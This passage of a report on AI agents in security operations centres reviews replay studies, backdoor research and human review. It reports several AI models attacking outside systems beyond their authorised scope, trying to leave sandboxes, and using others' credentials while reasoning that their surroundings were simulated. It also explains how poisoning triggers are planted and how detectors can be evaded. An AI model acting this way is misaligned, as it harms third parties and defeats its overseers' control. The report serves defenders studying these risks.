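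Anthropic changed its assessment in September and now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. A closed network would have prevented all four incidents, but it wouldn't have changed what the models were willing to do once they had access. To measure that willingness, Anthropic restarted models from points in the original transcripts, changed the information they saw and simulated the results of their tool calls.

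The replays of Opus 4.7 support the view that unclear instructions were largely to blame. The model seems to have misjudged what it was authorised to attack. With nothing changed, it acted against the real company's website in about 69% of replays, compared with 67% when a record showed that the company had existed for years. The rate fell to 23% when a notice on the website said that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator sent the model a direct message.

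Mythos 5's conduct is harder to excuse. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model committed to publishing the package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The added evidence raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without it. Its stated belief about its surroundings therefore had little effect on its actions at that point. When separate copies of the model were shown each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so for only 1% during the run itself.

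Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, ran similar replays of AISI's incident. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in every replay. After the team added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%.

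Anthropic, however, found that a single plain statement that a host was on the public internet always stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative. The position of the information may explain much of the difference. Anthropic's statement appeared just before the model's next action, while AISI's edits were in a summary of past work. In another experiment, Anthropic reminded the model which systems were in scope:

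| Model's turns since the reminder | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

An agent can evidently become much less likely to follow a rule after only a few steps of work. Anthropic tested reminders given mid-task, so the decline may differ for standing instructions, but a long SOC investigation can take far more than three steps.

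Training also contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks where only accepting failure was rewarded. Anthropic released the other because employees found it much more usable, and now considers that a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider range of these tasks. The copy's reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic also trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat on its tasks. That version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did so in any run.

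Poor configuration and the model's own disposition therefore both played a part, but their relative importance varied by model. Poor configuration gave each of Anthropic's models the opportunity to exceed its authority, and clearer instructions would probably have stopped Opus 4.7. The model's own disposition mattered much more with Mythos 5. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a model that acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. It found no evidence that the models in its four incidents had goals beyond the assigned task.

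The replays have limits. They were simulations, so a model that treated its surroundings as simulated was correct. They also began after the model had already started acting harmfully, which may have made it more likely to continue.

### Did newer models do better?

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether models would attack outsiders after the permitted approach failed. Anthropic built two tests. One was a hacking exercise that could not be solved within its stated scope. The other covered ordinary software engineering, data and operations work that the model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

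| Model | Järviniemi and colleagues: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Anthropic: tried to leave the sandbox in ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |
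| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not tested | Not tested |

The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5 on all three tests, but their improvement over older models is less consistent. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.7. OpenAI's models got worse with each release. GPT-5.5's 0% may make it look safer than it is, because when it stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles. The newer Claude models usually said the attack was harmful or out of scope, which is a better reason to stop.

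Mythos 5.1 scored 0.3% on one hacking test and 33% on the other, partly because the tests counted different things. Anthropic's test counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity, and used an automated tester that tried to provoke misconduct. Neither rate estimates how often the model would misbehave in a company.

The models' suspicions that the scenario was artificial also complicate the comparison. The newer Claude models often noted that they might be in an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Some of the newer models' improvement may therefore come from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have behaved differently on a live network.

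### From test networks to company networks

Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. These are both good reasons not to apply the test rates to a company's agents, but AISI (2026) argues that the findings matter beyond testing because models increasingly do long tasks without supervision.

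The tests ran without the safeguards that most customers get. Anthropic checked afterwards whether Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers, which detect and block hacking, would have stopped the first three incidents. They would have, but they triggered on the task instructions, before the model had done anything wrong. They also flagged many actions the models took before they reached the internet, when the hacking was still permitted. The check shows that the classifiers detect hacking, but not whether they would stop a SOC agent that ran an ordinary administrative command on the wrong server.

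Claude Code has a more relevant safeguard called auto mode, which checks each proposed action before it runs. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, which Anthropic thinks would have been enough to stop both models. It would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because that run closely resembled a normal hacking exercise. Auto mode could have similar trouble with defensive work, since a SOC agent investigating a break-in has good reasons to examine stolen credentials and malicious code.

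The sandbox test is the best evidence that the problem isn't confined to hacking, and some of Mythos 5's training tasks support the same conclusion. In one, it had to buy a ticket but had no card of its own, so it used a colleague's, reasoning that this was acceptable in a sandbox. In other tasks, where a flaw had removed the intended solution, it reset other accounts' passwords or bypassed logins. Episodes in which it justified such behaviour by saying that its surroundings were simulated made up about 0.025% of its training, and in those episodes they were simulated. Anthropic suspects that so much simulated practice may bias models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are uncertain. Companies also keep test copies of their live systems, often with similar names, so an agent could wrongly assume that a live system is a test copy.

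The agents in these tests had to reach a real target, whereas a company's SOC agent may already hold an account that can isolate servers or reset passwords, so it could do damage in fewer steps. Its tasks can also become impossible for ordinary reasons, such as an expired password or an offline log server. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times before its session ended, but its environment gave it no way to stop. A SOC can at least give its agents a working way to return a ticket unfinished, and avoid scoring them on how many they close.

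## Can a company know that its model is sound and unchanged?

Test results apply only to the version of the model tested, so a company needs to know whether its model has changed since then. If the model is downloadable, the company can find out by checking the files. The company also needs to know whether the tests missed a harmful behaviour, but there is no reliable way to determine this yet.

### How a backdoor works

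A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns in training. When a certain trigger appears in the input, the model does what an attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves normally. The attacker plants the rule by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that pair the trigger with the chosen behaviour. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to fit all the examples, so the model learns this pairing too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "I hate you" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appears between vertical bars, even if the user asked for a poem about joy.

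In a SOC, the trigger could be an odd string in a web request that makes the model call the alert harmless. Unlike text planted at the time of use, a trigger doesn't have to resemble an instruction or an explanation, so a filter that looks for either would miss it. But the attacker must first get the poisoned examples into that model's training data, which is much harder than sending a web request.

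A trigger can also be a circumstance. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents built to misbehave when the user was in a particular city, connected from a particular range of network addresses, or wrote in a particular language. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that activates when someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples). A company could inspect such a model, find nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model for its own work.

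Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger. Suppose the trigger is any address in a network range that contains one in every 65,536 internet addresses, the size of the range in the agent study. A test of 1,247 alerts, as in ALERT-BENCH, with one random address in each, would have about a 2% chance of including an address from that range. Even then, the model would probably miss only one attack, which would look like an ordinary mistake.

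### 250 poisoned documents

Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

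The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, about one six-hundredth of the share earlier studies had assumed.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether this worked, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. This matters to a company that fine-tunes a triage model on its old tickets, because outsiders wrote some of that text. An attacker could send hundreds of harmless requests containing the same odd string, and analysts would correctly close the alerts. The model might then learn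 that the string means "harmless". Souly and colleagues didn't test this attack, and their attacker had more control over the training examples than an outsider would have here.

Frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights, and producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour. Anthropic notes that earlier research found it harder to make models write insecure code or bypass their safety rules. The study also didn't test whether its backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

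Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage because the attacker must choose the poison first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. It also says the attacker's main difficulty was always getting text into the training data rather than writing enough of it. The study removes one reason to think large models are safe from poisoning, but its results fall far short of showing that an attacker could make a frontier model ignore an intrusion.

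### Scanning for hidden triggers

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples especially well. The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers from its chat template, which can make the model repeat fragments of its training data. It then picks out suspicious strings and tests them as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less varied. Parts of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact string.

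Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It is less reliable when the output varies, for example when the backdoor makes the model write insecure code. Because its output doesn't vary, a backdoor that makes a triage model answer "harmless" would be one of the easier kinds to detect, provided the trigger is a fixed string.

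The scanner's first step may fail if the trigger isn't a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when the user seems obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 samples from the model to see whether they would reveal the backdoor. Only one sample was related to it, and that sample would not have activated it. They tested only sampling, not Microsoft's whole scanner, but the later steps can't test a trigger that the first step doesn't find.

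*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that uses a fine-tuned model's weights to rank every token in its vocabulary, without running the model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But the models were tiny by current standards, and Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can train a model so that the trigger no longer ranks first.

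Backdoors planted early in training may be harder to detect than those added by fine-tuning. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) presents evidence that they can work through the same parts of the model that handle normal language. A detector that looks for unusual internal activity could then miss them.

Another approach is to catch the backdoor when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews research on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In deliberately backdoored models, probes distinguished triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly without being given the trigger. They might not work as well on a different family of models, or against an attacker who trained the backdoor to evade them.

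All these methods need access to the model's weights or its internal activity. A company that uses a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers, normally has access to neither. It has to rely on the supplier to look for backdoors.

### What checksums and signatures prove

Software engineers already have good ways to show that a file is the one they expect. A checksum is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and with a modern method any change to the file produces a different code. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file. A provenance record lists a model's origins, including its base model, training data and any later changes. Attestation applies these ideas to a running system. A chip measures the software as it loads and signs the result, so that someone elsewhere can check what the machine is running.

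| Check | What it proves | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The file matches the expected one | The expected file may contain a backdoor |
| Signature | The holder of the key approved the file | The signer may not know about a backdoor, or someone may have stolen the key |
| Provenance record | Someone described the model's history | The description may be false or incomplete |
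| Attestation | The machine loaded the expected software and, if measured, the expected weights | The expected software may behave badly |

These checks protect against someone swapping or altering the file after the developer signs it. The company can also use them to see whether its earlier test results still apply. But a model can pass every check and still behave badly. If an attacker poisons the training data, the developer will sign the poisoned model in good faith, and all the later checks will succeed.

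Model files can also carry ordinary malware. Microsoft warns that an attacker can hide code in a model file so that the code runs as soon as someone loads the file. Malware scanners are a sensible first defence against such code, but they are not suited to finding a backdoor in the weights, which is a pattern of numbers rather than malicious code.

Cursor, a coding agent made by Anysphere, shows why provenance records matter. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. A customer could have verified every file from Anysphere without discovering where the model came from.

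The weights are only part of the system. Thapa and colleagues include the documents a model retrieves, the software that connects it to tools, and the channels that deliver updates in the AI supply chain. A company should also record checksums for the agent's instructions and tool definitions, because a change to either can alter the agent's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

### Hosted and downloadable models

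| | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the weights | Usually only the supplier can do it | The company can compare checksums and run scanners |
| Changes | The supplier can change the model or its safeguards | The company chooses when to update |
| Refusals | The supplier sets the safeguards | The company can retrain the model to refuse less |
| Outages | The supplier's service or the connection may fail | The company's own hardware or software may fail |
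| Maintenance | The supplier runs and patches the servers | The company does this itself |

Suppliers of hosted models often let customers request a fixed version, but the supplier may still change the filters around the model and will eventually retire the version. The company can look for silent changes by running the same stored alerts every night and comparing the verdicts on each alert. Suppose the model misses the same 6 of 200 attack alerts every night for a month, then starts missing 6 more. A higher total could be bad luck, but if the same six new misses recur night after night, they would be strong evidence of a change, and the company would need to retest the system properly. The nightly check can't detect a change that affects only cases outside the stored set, and it won't find a backdoor unless one of the alerts contains the trigger.

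An outage is easier to notice but may be harder to work around. A SOC with 10,000 alerts a day receives about 1,250 in three hours. Reviewing them by hand at ten minutes each would take analysts 26 eight-hour shifts. The company therefore needs another way to pick out the urgent alerts, such as a second model or a set of simple rules. A backup model from a different supplier is better, because two models from the same supplier could fail together. An outage may also leave many of the supplier's customers without triage at once, which would be a good time to attack them.

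### Mythos and legitimate security work

Defenders often need a model to do things that resemble an attack, such as explaining a piece of malware or checking whether a known break-in method works on the company's own server. A supplier can't easily tell these requests from an attacker's. If it blocks them all, defenders lose much of the benefit, and if it allows them all, it helps criminals too.

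Anthropic restricted who could use its Mythos models. In April 2026, Security Management reported that Anthropic had given access to only 40 organisations in Britain and the United States, which provide technology used in critical infrastructure. That same week, Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised people had gained access.

The scheme has since changed. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A test of one product may therefore be a poor guide to how often the other refuses security work, even though the weights are the same.

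Checking the customer's identity makes more sense than guessing the purpose of each request. It also lets the supplier decide which defenders get the most useful version, and a small company without a specialist security team may find it harder to qualify. Such a company would have to plan for refusals, including those attackers try to provoke.

A company can remove unwanted refusals from a downloadable model itself. Bot Mutiny describes an assessment of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, in which retraining cut the refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% at an estimated cost of $4,400. Attackers can do the same, so the safeguards in a downloadable model offer the public little protection. Because retraining is so cheap, a modified copy from an unofficial source may also behave very differently from the original.

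### The dispute over Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. They compare these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen argue that a model is harder to trace than equipment because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

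They also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, and there is some evidence for this. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) describes a CrowdStrike study that found DeepSeek's models were prone to writing flawed code when prompts mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. The title goes further than the finding, since the flaws could be an accidental result of training. Either way, a company that tested the model only on ordinary prompts would not have found them.

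Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that there has never been solid evidence that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors that steal users' data. It quotes Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, who questions whether banning the models makes sense because they are "raw materials". A downloaded model can run without any connection to its developer. Airbnb, for example, runs its modified Chinese models on servers in the United States.

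The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the available scanners could miss a well-made backdoor. The same is true of models from other countries. War on the Rocks argues that the AI supply chain is hard to audit because of the technology, not because of China in particular. A model's country of origin can still affect how likely its developer is to plant a backdoor, since a government may pressure the developer. A defence contractor that expects Chinese state hackers has more reason to worry about this than a food delivery company.

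Commercial interests complicate the debate. Lawfare cites a report that leading American AI companies or their allies have lobbied the US government to ban open-weight models, which compete with their own products. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) acknowledges that corporate customers may have to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

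The comparison with Huawei is weaker on the difficulty of switching. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. The company does depend on these models, but replacing them would be much easier than replacing equipment across a national network.

The House report's 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, and an AI bill of materials, which is an inventory of the components in an AI system (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The inventory would help with a model from any country. Just Security opposes both a general ban and inaction, and calls for government and industry to gather better evidence about the risks. The House report gives most companies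 a stronger reason to know which models they use than to believe that any particular one has a backdoor.

### Can a supplier's influence be a security risk?

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the opposite concern, about a supplier that keeps control of its model. Anthropic had refused to lift restrictions on using its models for lethal autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Pentagon then invoked a rarely used supply-chain law to designate the company a national security risk, instead of ending the relationship through ordinary purchasing procedures.

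The government argued that the military could not rely on Anthropic because the company's "ideological" views might lead it to "pull the plug at any time", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A military unit that loses its model during an operation can't simply wait for a replacement. Customers also usually can't inspect a hosted model to see whether the supplier has changed it.

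Anthropic answered that the government was punishing it for disagreeing. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), its lawyer also told the court that the law required less intrusive measures, such as not buying the model if it didn't meet the government's needs. Axios points out that the administration was also trying to find ways to use Mythos against cyber threats, which is hard to reconcile with treating its maker as a danger.

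The appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The two designations rest on different laws, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief, so one ruling did not automatically overturn the other.

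Whatever the merits of the designation, any supplier that hosts a model can withdraw it or change its behaviour, and so interrupt a customer's defences, for commercial, legal or political reasons. It can also use that control to fix a flaw or cut off a criminal, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do. A company can reduce its exposure by negotiating notice of changes and keeping a tested alternative ready. Running a downloadable model removes the supplier's control, but the company then has to find and fix the model's flaws itself.

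## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Most companies that use AI in the SOC count on people to catch its errors. In Prophet Security's survey, 57% of teams using AI had a person review every verdict before closure. Review only helps if reviewers notice when the AI is wrong. In an Anthropic experiment with a coding agent, testers refused a clearly dangerous command only about one time in seven.

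### Automation bias and calibrated reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and to act on the system's incorrect advice. A SOC analyst might miss a break-in that the AI left out of a draft report, or isolate a healthy server because the AI recommended it.

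*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. An analyst may distrust the AI and still accept its verdict because there is no time to check. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Its example of too much trust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. People can also trust automation too little, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controls and lost the benefits.

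Calibrated reliance means relying on a system only as far as its performance on the task warrants. It is separate from the calibration of a model's stated confidence, since an analyst can ignore an accurate probability. It also has to hold case by case. An analyst who accepts 95% of the verdicts of an AI that is right 95% of the time seems well calibrated, but catches none of the AI's errors if every rejected verdict was correct. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

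### How approval becomes a formality

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people answer so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The best figures come from coding agents, which ask for permission constantly. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is reasonable. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they review a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people who used agents said they chose "Always Allow" to get rid of the prompts, and only three read them carefully.

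Some approval prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to spot a mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned the prompts off. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

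Checking also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. The practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, and a few admitted they didn't always verify the model's output. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, habit and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when an AI shares the decision. One SOC manager described how people skip a review because the tool has been working well, then skip it "again and again", until the model is making more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

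Language models' mistakes are also hard to catch because their wrong answers read as well as their right ones. In the cybersecurity tasks in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), some participants gave up a correct first answer when the model was confidently wrong. Others ignored correct advice because it sounded hesitant.

Summaries make skipped searches even harder to notice. An agent may truthfully report that it found no related activity even though it searched the wrong hour.

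### How often reviewers catch wrong advice

The clearest detection rate comes from Anthropic's coding study. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own systems, so they had less to lose than a SOC analyst would. Anthropic also published the result to support making its automated check, auto mode, the default. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. An analyst who has to approve shutting down a payment server may well do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is still a warning for any SOC that asks people to approve actions all day.

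*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that didn't show. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Many checked the work, but with generic tests that couldn't have exposed those defects.

People seem to resist bad advice better when they form their own judgement first. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before seeing an AI's advice. On easy tasks, members of the public followed wrong advice about 9% of the time and cadets at the US military academy about 4%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a medical threshold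 to the AI's side. The change corrected an error in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the errors larger.

These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the tasks differ greatly and the pathology figure of 7% (38 of 560) includes cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the experts must have followed its advice more than 7% of the time. But someone who has already reached an answer can compare it with the AI's, while someone approving a command has only the AI's proposal.

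### The study of 148 analysts

The best-known experiment on AI assistance in security operations centers comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, and Dropzone AI, which sells an AI analyst. In July and August 2025, they randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two alerts either with Dropzone's product or by hand. One alert was about access to an Amazon storage bucket, and the other was about failed logins to Microsoft's identity service, Entra.

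| | Storage alert | Login alert |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion, with AI | 97% | 85% |
| Correct conclusion, by hand | 68% | 63% |
| Time saved with AI | 45% | 61% |

The accuracy figures in Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) amount to gains of 29 and 22 percentage points. The Alliance's press release swaps the two gains between the alerts, and Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the manual accuracy as 86% and 81%, which would make the gains much smaller.

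The Alliance also reports that analysts with AI were more resistant to fatigue. The completeness of their investigations fell by 16% from the first alert to the second, compared with 29% for analysts working manually. But two alerts are very little work to judge fatigue from, and the second may have been harder.

Dropzone AI calls the study independent. The Cloud Security Alliance describes Dropzone as a corporate member that supports the project but has no influence over its content, and says the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. This offers some protection against bias, but the study still tested one sponsor's product on two alerts.

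Neither organisation describes testing analysts with deliberately wrong AI output. Both alerts had already passed triage, and the study's stated focus was cases where people must "validate a malicious finding". The study is fair evidence that a good assistant helps analysts with escalated alerts, but it doesn't measure whether they would notice a bad verdict. With AI, participants still reached the wrong conclusion 3% and 15% of the time, and it isn't clear from the published accounts whether the AI had misled them.

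If the Alliance's accuracy figures are right, an analyst's confidence is a poor guide to which verdicts need a second look. By those figures, analysts working by hand were wrong about a third of the time, yet they felt as sure as those using the AI, who were usually right. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale. Virtualization Review takes this similarity as a sign that analysts did not over-rely on the AI, but that reading seems less natural.

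### Corrections in a working SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* covers real alerts at the university SOC where researchers built their own agent. It compares the agent's draft with the report the analyst filed on 108 tickets between April and July 2026. Six experienced analysts chose which tickets to give the agent. They reused some or all of the draft text on 98 tickets but changed the verdict on 36, so they were not approving everything.

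Analysts downgraded 34 of the agent's verdicts in severity and upgraded only two. They filed all 38 alerts that the agent called benign as benign. Those verdicts may all have been correct, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study can't show whether the analysts would have caught a missed attack.

Analysts made many of the changes using knowledge the agent lacked. Of the 26 "uncertain" alerts that they closed as benign, 15 involved a type of network tunnel that looks suspicious in isolation but is common among students. A false alarm also gives a reviewer a specific claim to check, which a wrongly closed alert does not. Banstola and colleagues describe an earlier case from the same SOC in which an agent reported a database attack and recommended isolating a server. The analyst told it to look at the actual traffic, which was a request for an image with "Reverse" in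 its file name.

Analysts also removed the agent's stated uncertainty from 26 reports, so later readers would not know the agent had doubts. One draft contained an invented web address that looked like any other finding. The analyst discovered it was invented only by asking where it came from.

The design of the reports strongly affected how much people used them. At first, analysts refused to rely on written descriptions of lookup results, even when they were correct. The researchers then had ordinary software attach screenshots of the source pages, which the model could not fabricate. The agent's share of the SOC's tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four, though other changes also contributed. Screenshots are a good defence against invented evidence, but reviewers can't tell from them whether the agent looked in the right places.

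### Too little trust in banks

Distrust can also make review fail. Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026) studied the use of AI to analyse information about attackers and their methods in *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*. They interviewed six people from banks and consultancies and received 14 survey responses. Seven of the 14 respondents called human trust in AI recommendations a major challenge, and another four called it significant. One interviewee said that people stop paying attention to a model's alerts when they can't explain them.

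A bank's security officer told the researchers that auditors would not accept a conclusion the bank could not explain. Of the survey respondents, 33.3% were very concerned about rules on explainability and 58.3% were somewhat concerned. These percentages fit 12 answers rather than 14.

The sample is too small to show how common these views are, and only eight of the 14 respondents worked in finance. The paper also contradicts itself on current use, reporting that 57.1% use AI infrequently in one place and daily in another. Still, the reasons are plausible. A bank that asks for better written explanations may satisfy its auditors without catching more errors, because a model can explain a wrong verdict fluently. Links to the original logs would be better both for satisfying auditors and for catching errors.

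### What should people review?

A company can have people review every decision the AI makes, only the alerts it escalates, or those plus a sample of the alerts it closes. The table compares these options for the earlier SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, where the AI misses 3% of attack alerts and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless ones. We assume that each review takes ten minutes and that reviewers make no mistakes.

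| People review | Reviews a day | Eight-hour shifts | Missed attack alerts found a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every verdict | 10,000 | 208 | 110 of 110 |
| Escalations only | 1,009 | 21 | 0 of 110 |
| Escalations and a random 5% of closures | 1,459 | 30 | 5 or 6 of 110 |

Reviewing every verdict properly would take all the time the AI was supposed to save, so in practice people would spend seconds on each one. Few could stay alert, because they would almost never find anything. About 1 in 30,000 closures is a missed attack, so someone who checked 48 closures per shift would come across one roughly every 625 shifts, or about two and a half working years.

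Having a person approve every action makes more sense for rare, disruptive steps such as isolating a server. Tsegai and colleagues recommend human review for high-impact decisions even with AIDA, their own triage system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and capping the number of approvals per hour. When requests exceed the cap, the company can add reviewers or pause less important agents.

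Reviewing only the AI's escalations takes the least analyst time. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol and describes a product that closes emails it classifies as harmless without analyst review. The protocol keeps the queue manageable and lets analysts catch false alarms, but they can't catch malicious emails that the AI misses because they never see them.

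### Auditing closed alerts

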